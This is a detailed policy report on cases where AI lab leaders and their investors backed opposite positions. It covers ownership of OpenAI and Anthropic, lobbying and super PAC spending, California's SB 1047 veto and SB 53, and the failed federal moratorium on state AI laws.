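# When AI lab leaders and their investors back opposite policies

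## Who owns the labs and how investors can influence policy

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that build some of the world's most capable AI models. Both have raised tens of billions of dollars from outside investors, several of whom also sell them chips or computing power. As governments have started to write rules for these models, lab leaders and their investors have sometimes asked for opposite policies.

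Nvidia, for example, has invested in Anthropic even though their chief executives disagree about chip exports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued since at least January 2025 that the United States should keep its best AI chips out of China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company is the leading designer of those chips, called the American export controls a failure in May 2025. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, put Nvidia's investment at $10 billion, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) records a commitment of another $10 billion when Anthropic went public that November.

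A divergence is a documented case in which a lab's leaders and one of its investors publicly backed, lobbied for or funded opposite outcomes on the same policy. "Leaders" means the chief executive, the president and other senior executives. Calling a case a divergence does not mean that either side pressured the other. Huang and Amodei disagreed in public while their companies still did business, and showing that either side used the money involved to influence the other would require separate evidence.

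### Who holds the shares

The figures for Anthropic are fairly reliable because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its large shareholders. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to the final prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The evidence on OpenAI's ownership is patchier. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, said in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) that it would own about 13% after investing a further $30 billion. It paid the second of three instalments in July and planned the last for 1 October 2026, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Amazon owns roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

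Most of the other numbers come from a document that spread online in April 2026, supposedly OpenAI's internal list of shareholders. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* gives the top entries as Microsoft with 26.79%, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation with 25.8%, SoftBank with 11.66%, Amazon with 4.66% and Nvidia with 3.47%. The document remains unconfirmed, and copies differ. An anonymous web page, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), lists Amazon at 5.88%.

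Microsoft's line also looks too high. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI then sold $122 billion of new shares, about 14% of the company, at a valuation of $852 billion. If Microsoft bought none of them, its stake would have fallen to 86% of its previous level, or about 23%. That is Siegler's estimate, made when Microsoft did not seem to be joining the round.

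| Investor | Labs held and approximate share | Source of the figure | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, 23–27%; Anthropic, about 1.3% before the IPO | Siegler; Longport | Supplies cloud computing, resells Claude |
| Amazon | Anthropic, 14.6%; OpenAI, about 5% | Lichtenberg; Insider Monkey | Supplies chips and cloud computing, resells Claude, sells its own Nova models |
| Google | Anthropic, 13.4% | Lichtenberg | Supplies chips and cloud computing, resells Claude, sells its own Gemini models |
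| SoftBank | OpenAI, about 13% | SoftBank | Technology investment and telecoms |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, 3.5–4%; Anthropic, about 2.6% before the IPO | Siegler; Longport | Designs AI chips |
| Thrive Capital | OpenAI, about 2% | Parameter, from the leaked document | Venture capital |
| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, perhaps 0.8% | *Leaked Cap Table* | Venture capital |

The last row has the weakest source in the table and is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia also invested in xAI, Elon Musk's lab, in 2024. Nvidia's stake in Anthropic has changed since Siegler's estimate. Later funding rounds diluted it, while $10 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share buys about 120 million shares, a little under 1% of the company. Amazon holds notes, a form of loan that can turn into shares, and Lichtenberg reports that converting them all would raise its stake in Anthropic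 to 23.6%.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are strategic investors: each is also a supplier, customer or competitor of a lab it part-owns. Three of the four own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler reads the stakes as hedges on these companies' own AI work, which seems right. An investor hedged this way loses little if a rule shifts business from OpenAI to Anthropic, but a rule that shrinks the whole market hurts both its stakes and its own AI business.

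Leading the Future is a network of political committees that launched in August 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic has given money to a rival group, so a Leading the Future donor that also owned part of Anthropic would be funding a campaign against its own company's policy. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) names the donors as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the SV Angel founder Ron Conway and the software company Perplexity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) lists none of them among the backers of Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, who include Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

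It is unclear whether any donor to Leading the Future owns Anthropic shares, because both lists are partial, Bloomberg's covers only one round, and an investor can hold shares indirectly through someone else's fund. Since 19 November 2026, any of them has also been able to buy shares on the Nasdaq.

### Why the same rule costs them different amounts

Suppose a state requires every developer of a large AI model to test it for dangerous abilities, publish the results and report serious accidents. A lab such as Anthropic already employs people who do this, so the added expense would be small compared with its other expenses. A rival that had been skipping the tests would have to start paying for them.

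A venture capital firm has different interests in the rule. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in hundreds of start-ups, and if the leaked figure is even roughly right, OpenAI is a small holding among them. A million-dollar compliance bill is negligible for OpenAI but could equal a year's salaries at a young company. Lawmakers can remove that direct cost by exempting small developers, but this leaves the worry that start-ups will grow large enough to be covered, or that many states will write different versions of the rule. Leading the Future raised the second worry explicitly when it began. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the group's two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, attacking forces that want to "erect a patchwork of regulation".

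Some venture firms hold fewer, larger investments. Thrive Capital first backed OpenAI in 2022, when investors valued it at $29 billion. *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one Thrive fund has since grown to about $3.7 billion, mostly because of OpenAI and SpaceX. Such a firm cares about OpenAI's fortunes much as OpenAI's own staff do, and a rule aimed only at the largest labs would affect it far more than a firm with a thousand small investments. It can also sell its shares instead of trying to influence policy, and Thrive has been selling part of its stake.

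Cloud suppliers earn money when labs train and run models, so a rule that slows a lab down threatens their sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. But long contracts reduce this risk. Lichtenberg found that Anthropic has promised Google at least about $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic would still owe that money if a law delayed Claude by six months. Google and Amazon would lose further growth and the value of their Anthropic shares, on which they had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion at the IPO price. Both also build their own models, so they would have to obey the same law.

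Where a chip designer is allowed to sell can be its main policy concern. An export ban closes a market to Nvidia but costs Anthropic almost nothing, and it may hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Critics have accused lab leaders of supporting regulation that would benefit their own companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get such regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues say they want rules because the technology is dangerous. Either motive would lead them to give the same testimony, so we can't infer their motive from it. The same caution applies to investors. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, stands to gain from light regulation, but he has also argued at length that slowing technology does harm. A financial interest makes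 each side's position unsurprising, but it is poor evidence that either is insincere.

### Influence within the company

An investor who dislikes a lab's policy can try to change it from inside. The usual tools are votes and board seats, but investors can also use contracts. Amazon and Google, the largest outside shareholders in Anthropic, have given up their votes. Their shares gain voting rights only when they sell them to a buyer unconnected to them.

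Investors can attach conditions to money they have promised but not yet paid. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon similarly invested $15 billion in OpenAI at once and held back $35 billion until OpenAI met certain conditions, one of which Siegler thought might be a stock market listing. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July 2026. These conditions are commercial, and nobody has reported one that mentions a bill or a safety policy. They can still affect safety indirectly, because a lab that must reach a revenue figure by a fixed date has more to lose from each month it holds a model back for testing.

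Supply contracts affect the labs' daily operations more directly. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced investments from Amazon and Nvidia together with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing capacity. Anthropic also owes its suppliers money. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes through which the chip company Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip costs, at 9% interest that accumulates rather than being paid in cash. Anthropic also relies increasingly on cloud providers' marketplaces to sell Claude. Their share of its revenue grew from 11% in 2023 to roughly 44% between January and September 2026.

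In prospectus passages that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that they might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, or learn things about its business that help them compete. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, has said that the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. These statements show that the investors have leverage, but they don't show that any investor has used it. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to avoid being sued later for not disclosing them. A supplier that used its leverage against a lab would also lose fees and lower the value of its own shares in the lab.

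Company law gives the labs' directors some room to resist pressure from investors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, lists the interests to be balanced as stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its chosen purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI took the same legal form in October 2025, with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

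In an ordinary company, a director who turned down a lucrative contract for the public's sake would have to explain how this ultimately served shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, the public purpose can be the explanation. But the law in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, requires directors to balance these interests without specifying how much weight each should get. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance, so a member of the public who thinks a lab has betrayed its mission has no claim under that law. The people who can enforce the public purpose are therefore the people whose returns it may reduce, and whether it protects anything depends heavily on who picks the directors.

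### Influence through politics

An investor who cannot change a lab's position can try to influence lawmakers instead. This does not require owning shares, and American law allows several ways to do it.

Lobbying is the oldest way for investors to influence policy. A company hires people to argue its case to legislators and officials. At the federal level, it must report every quarter how much it spent and which issues it lobbied on. It does not have to report which side it took, so a filing that lists an AI bill does not prove that the company opposed it.

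Elections have stricter rules. A company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office, but it may set up a political action committee (PAC) and pay its running costs. The donations come from employees who choose to give, up to $5,000 each per year, and the PAC can normally give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. Contributions of that size help a company get a hearing more than they help it get the result it wants.

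A super PAC, by contrast, may raise unlimited money from companies and individuals and spend it, mostly on advertising, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must publish its donors, so outsiders know who funded Leading the Future, which had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) lists Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz as individual donors, along with Brockman. Brockman's donation is evidence of what one of OpenAI's leaders wants, but it did not come from the company.

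The last vehicle is the 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may campaign on policy without limit, do election work as long as this is not its main activity, and keep its donors secret. Public First Action, which favours AI safeguards and has several PACs attached to it, is a 501(c)(4). CNBC reports that it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, which disclosed the gift itself. A spokesman said that the group may spend Anthropic's money only on educating the public about AI policy. The group's head, Brad Carson, said that employees of OpenAI and Google had also donated, but he did not have to name them, and his statement is the only evidence available to readers. Anyone can check who finances Leading the Future's super PAC, but much of the money on the side of stricter rules is anonymous, so the two networks' donors cannot be fully compared.

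The networks also do not divide cleanly into labs and investors. Before Leading the Future existed, OpenAI and one of its shareholders, Andreessen Horowitz, both supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in 2025. The two networks' stated aims are also closer than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that each accepts some guardrails and that Carson would accept a federal law overriding the states' laws if it were comprehensive enough.

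### Investors who want stricter rules

Some of Anthropic's earliest investors worry about AI more than most of the industry does. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was among its first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. He led its first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. In March 2023 he signed its open letter, which asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and asked governments to step in if they refused. No leading lab stopped, including Anthropic.

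Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same 2021 round. He influences policy mostly through grants. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has for years been among the largest funders of research and advocacy on AI risk. One recipient was the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored a California safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. A grant is weaker evidence of a funder's views than a signature, since funders do not endorse everything their grantees do, but Moskovitz has still helped fund a push for stricter regulation than most labs were asking for.

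In the case of the pause, an investor asked for restraint and the lab carried on, which reversed their usual roles. Investors as a group have no position on AI policy, so it is necessary to identify the investor in each case.

### Deciding who prevailed

There are four things to check after a conflict of this kind, and they can point in different directions.

The simplest measure of influence is whether the bill passed or its opponents blocked it. The final text matters as much as the vote, because opponents who cannot defeat a bill often get what they want by amending it. In a fight over a seat, the measure is the election result. Another measure is the company's stated position afterwards. A lab that drops its support for a bill after an investor objects may have yielded, and one that repeats its view has at least not yielded in public. The last measure is whether the lab kept a specific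 safety commitment it had already published, such as to test a model before release or to refuse a certain use. This is the best evidence of influence within the company, and it is the hardest to observe from outside.

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers, shows how the winner of a policy fight can depend on the measure used. Alex Bores, a state legislator, helped lead the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul secured weaker reporting duties and penalties before she signed it, and Leading the Future then supported the final law. The group later spent about $8 million against Bores when he ran for Congress, and he lost his primary. The bill's supporters succeeded in getting a law passed, but they did much less well on its text and in the election.

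A side that gets the result it wanted may have had little to do with it. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024, with Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors. Fairshake opposed Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and Quiroz-Gutierrez credits the group with a role in his defeat. But Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven points on the same day, and he might well have lost anyway. Similarly, a governor who vetoes a bill may have had doubts about it before any investor called. Stronger evidence would be a change of course soon after the pressure, or a decision-maker's own account of what changed their mind, but both are uncommon.

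## California's safety bills of 2024 and 2025

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some of the disasters their largest models helped to cause. Exactly one year later, he signed a milder bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Some labs and their investors took opposite sides on the bills, while OpenAI and its investors were mostly on the same side.

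### What SB 1047 would have required

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered very few models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to anyone who trained such a model further (fine-tuning) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation.

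Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, include a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that explained how it would test the model for dangerous abilities. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. The bill's examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

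The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records about that customer for seven years. It would therefore have regulated Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers as well as developers.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages.

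### Where the labs and their investors stood

The clearest split was at Elon Musk's xAI, which had named Andreessen Horowitz among the key investors in its $6 billion funding round of May 2024. On 2 August, in a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill vague, harmful to start-ups and unconstitutional. On 26 August, two days before the final vote in the state Assembly, Musk posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

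The bill could have burdened Musk's own company, xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis and was likely to train models that the bill covered. Musk was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill. His post mentioned neither the bill's effect on xAI nor his dispute with OpenAI, and said that he had favoured regulating AI for more than 20 years. Nobody has reported that Andreessen Horowitz tried to change his mind, and the firm invested in xAI again that December. This case fits the definition of a divergence, and it had no visible effect on xAI's funding.

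Anthropic became more supportive of the bill over the summer. In July it offered its support if the bill was amended. It objected mainly that a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would write detailed rules for an immature science and that the state could punish a lab before any harm had happened. Wiener then changed the bill. Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the division, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty to take reasonable care.

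Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). He added that he wasn't certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

He gave three reasons for leaning towards the bill. First, companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it. Second, a company with a poor protocol would face greater legal liability after a disaster, which would give every lab a reason to write a good one. Third, labs would have to invest in the science of reducing risk. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, the short deadline for incident reports and the customer checks required of cloud providers. Dropping those checks would have saved work for Amazon and Google, which had both invested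 in Anthropic by then. But Anthropic was also their customer, and no source shows that either company asked it to object to the checks.

Google opposed the bill in its own letter to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google and Anthropic therefore diverged, though mildly, since Anthropic was only leaning in favour. The evidence on Amazon is weaker. A report by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, among the bill's opponents, and the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) names Amazon and Google as members. But companies often disagree with their trade groups on particular bills, so membership alone doesn't show that Amazon diverged from Anthropic.

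OpenAI's management sided with the opponents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to set the rules, arguing that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving state agencies a role in weapons risks. But he didn't argue that OpenAI would be unable to comply.

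Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, and The Markup counts it among the technology companies opposing the bill. The disagreement at OpenAI was between management and some former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that year, backed the bill partly because it protected whistleblowers. He told The Markup he did not trust the company to follow its own procedures when a lot of money was at stake.

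### The burden on start-ups and open models

The opponents' best argument was that the rules would apply to companies much smaller than OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that many start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover more companies each year. Start-ups would also have to pay outside lawyers for the audits and filings.

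Part of this argument is weak, because the bill's $100 million floor applied to the cost of computing for a single model, and a start-up that raises that much will spend it on many things. Any company that spends that much on one training run can afford a lawyer. The Assembly committee had pointed out in June that only the legislature could remove the floor.

The letter's argument about fine-tuning was stronger. The version of the bill that Andreessen Horowitz was reading covered any company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to adapt someone else's model, whatever they cost, even though computing gets cheaper every year. The August amendments fixed this by adding the permanent $10 million floor. The firm also complained that developers would need a way to shut down models that had already left their control. The committee had denied that the bill required this, but its summary of the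 text applied the duty to every covered model. The final version limits the duty to models "controlled by" the developer, so the critics seem to have found a real drafting error.

The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. This was an exaggeration. The bill required developers to certify their safety statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, so a developer who merely guessed wrong would not be guilty of it. Wiener removed the provision anyway.

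Open models were harder to deal with. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run or alter the model. In a letter for 14 business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked what would happen if someone else trained such a model on weapons data its developer had never used. It compared the developer to an engine maker required to guarantee that nobody will ever put the engine in a dangerous car.

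Calvin replied that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have started from scratch. This is a good answer for weak models. It is less reassuring for a company like Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open models in America, because Meta would fear the case where its model did help. Meta cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses ChatGPT. The bill would therefore have made open release riskier than closed release, and start-ups that build on free models would have suffered if Meta had published less. The bill's supporters could answer that a powerful model is more dangerous when nobody can recall it, so its developer should take more care.

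Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway, so we can learn little from his prediction about what the law would have done.

### The campaign and the veto

Opponents failed to stop the bill in the legislature. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May, and both houses approved the final version at the end of August, sending it to the governor.

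Much of the campaign was public. Wiener complained in a July 2024 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, about letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website that the two firms had aimed at start-up founders. Members of Congress joined the campaign. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the amended bill still had substantial problems, four days after sending their concerns to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, called the bill "ill-informed".

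Other efforts went through people who knew the governor. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece that favoured the bill. The investor Ron Conway, who later gave money to Leading the Future, also opposed the bill, according to the news report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). He had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. The Los Angeles Times found that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024. That money also covered dozens of other policies, so the share spent on SB 1047 is unknown.

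The National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade association, also opposed the bill, writing in early August "on behalf of our nation’s venture capital (VC) investors" (NVCA, 2024). A month later it joined the Chamber of Commerce's letter asking for a veto.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill differed somewhat from the investors' objections. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public "a false sense of security". Taken literally, this is a case for a wider bill. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing,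 which OpenAI had argued against.

Three weeks earlier the Chamber of Commerce had made the same complaint about cost and computing power, and had called the bill both too broad and too narrow. Newsom may have taken the argument from the Chamber. But he had warned against over-regulating at a conference in May, well before the lobbying peaked, and the Chamber quoted those words back to him. In the days before the veto, he said that with a bill like this, it "depends on who the last person on the call was". He came close to admitting that persuasion could settle the matter, but he did not say who had persuaded him.

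### What was left in SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would work out better rules. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one message announcing his amendments with the words "No liability".

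| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models that used over 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish one, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a new model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal once the developer publishes a report on the model |
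| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the training computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
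| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No duties |

SB 53 helps the public and the state find out what a lab is doing about dangerous abilities in its models, but it gives no official the power to stop a release. The state can fine a lab that breaks its own published plan, though the lab decides how demanding that plan is. Before the final vote, Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030.

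Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, a few days before it passed. The company said it would prefer a federal law, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington to agree on one. It also asked that later rules require developers to give more detail about the tests they run. The bill required little new of Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models.

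OpenAI was less supportive. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had urged Newsom to treat labs that signed up to federal or European safety agreements as complying with California's rules. The signed law adopted a small part of this idea by letting the state accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports, and OpenAI welcomed that part.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to state AI laws in general. In September 2025, its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, and its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that many such laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. Ramaswamy had made the same argument in the firm's 2024 letter to Wiener. After Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said some of its provisions suited start-ups but complained that it still regulated how companies develop the technology. The Chamber of Progress also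 opposed SB 53, which again put Anthropic at odds with a group that Amazon and Google belonged to.

### Who won

In 2025, Anthropic asked for a law and got it over the objections of Andreessen Horowitz, the country's most politically active venture firm. This was a win for Anthropic's leaders but not for lab leaders in general, since OpenAI's had again been closer to Andreessen Horowitz than to Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz was not among Anthropic's known investors, and the only opposition from Anthropic's own shareholders came through a trade group.

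The content of SB 53 suggests that the opponents had already won a good deal in 2024. In his letter to Newsom that year, Amodei listed what he thought any such law must contain. Transparency came first, but he warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so he also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 requires transparency but contains very little of the rest. Anthropic still endorsed it, presumably because the company thought nothing stronger could pass.

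Anthropic contributed to the narrowing by asking Wiener to abolish the Frontier Model Division and limit enforcement before harm occurred, so the opponents were not solely responsible for those changes. But Anthropic had listed liability for harm among SB 1047's benefits, and Wiener gave it up only after the veto. Investors were one part of the coalition that fought the bill, alongside Google, Meta, OpenAI, business groups and members of Congress, and no public evidence separates their influence from that of the others.

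Newsom's choices also suggest that liability was the obstacle. His main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size, yet he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His expert group may have changed his mind about thresholds. He also had more reason to act in 2025, after Congress had considered blocking state AI laws without passing anything to replace them. Still, the bills differ most in that SB 1047 included liability for harm and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have cost the labs and their investors the most.

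## Anthropic, Amazon and Google on overriding state AI laws

Congress can preempt, or override, a state law like SB 53 by passing a federal law on the same subject. In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years by adding a clause to a budget bill. Anthropic publicly opposed the clause. Google had asked for preemption, and Amazon reportedly lobbied for the clause. Yet by the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was circulating its own bill that would have overridden SB 53.

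### The ten-year moratorium

ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a “terrible idea”* quotes a version of the clause under which no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the clause would probably have overridden. Forty state attorneys general warned that it would cancel rules against deepfakes and discriminatory rent-setting algorithms.

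Congress had overridden state laws before, on trucking and food labels for instance, but it had replaced them with federal rules. The moratorium on state AI laws offered no replacement. In its detailed account *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the newsletter Obsolete, which was critical of the moratorium, described this as close to unprecedented.

Senate Republicans planned to pass the budget bill by a simple majority, which the rules allow only for provisions that affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million of new money for broadband. Under the proposal as it stood in late June, a state could keep its AI laws by refusing the money. If it took any, it would have to stop enforcing those laws or risk losing its whole share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. Montana's share was worth 22% of the state's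 budget and New York's only 0.3%, so the threat was weakest against states like New York, the kind most likely to regulate AI.

Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times that June. He sympathised with companies that wanted simpler rules, but he called the clause "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he wrote, there would be "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He wanted Congress to make developers publish how they test their models. Until then, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, states could pass narrow disclosure rules that would later give way to a national standard. Amodei therefore accepted preemption in principle, but objected to Congress overriding the states before it had any rule of its own.

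His critics thought he was naive about the states. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, as saying that the leading state bills went well beyond disclosure, to audits and even criminal penalties. He had a point, since SB 1047 had included yearly audits and Anthropic could not keep other states to the narrow rules it liked. But this supports a federal transparency law, which the moratorium did not contain.

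In the last days before the vote, the moratorium's sponsors cut it to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Those laws would still have been void if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, so the margin exaggerates the opposition.

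Anthropic got the result it wanted, but other opponents probably mattered more. Four Republican votes were enough to defeat the clause, and the Republicans who objected had their own reasons. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quotes Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on protecting musicians from AI imitations and Rick Scott of Florida on letting states innovate, not on Amodei's argument about catastrophic risk.

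### What Amazon and Google lobbied for

The most direct evidence that Anthropic's investors supported the moratorium is a Financial Times report, cited by Obsolete, that a lobbyist working for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was pushing for it. Bloomberg Government found that companies mostly left the fight to trade associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce. Microsoft was an exception, as its head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, warned in his own name against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the large companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it would look greedy. That would explain why they said so little, though it is one person's account of other people's motives.

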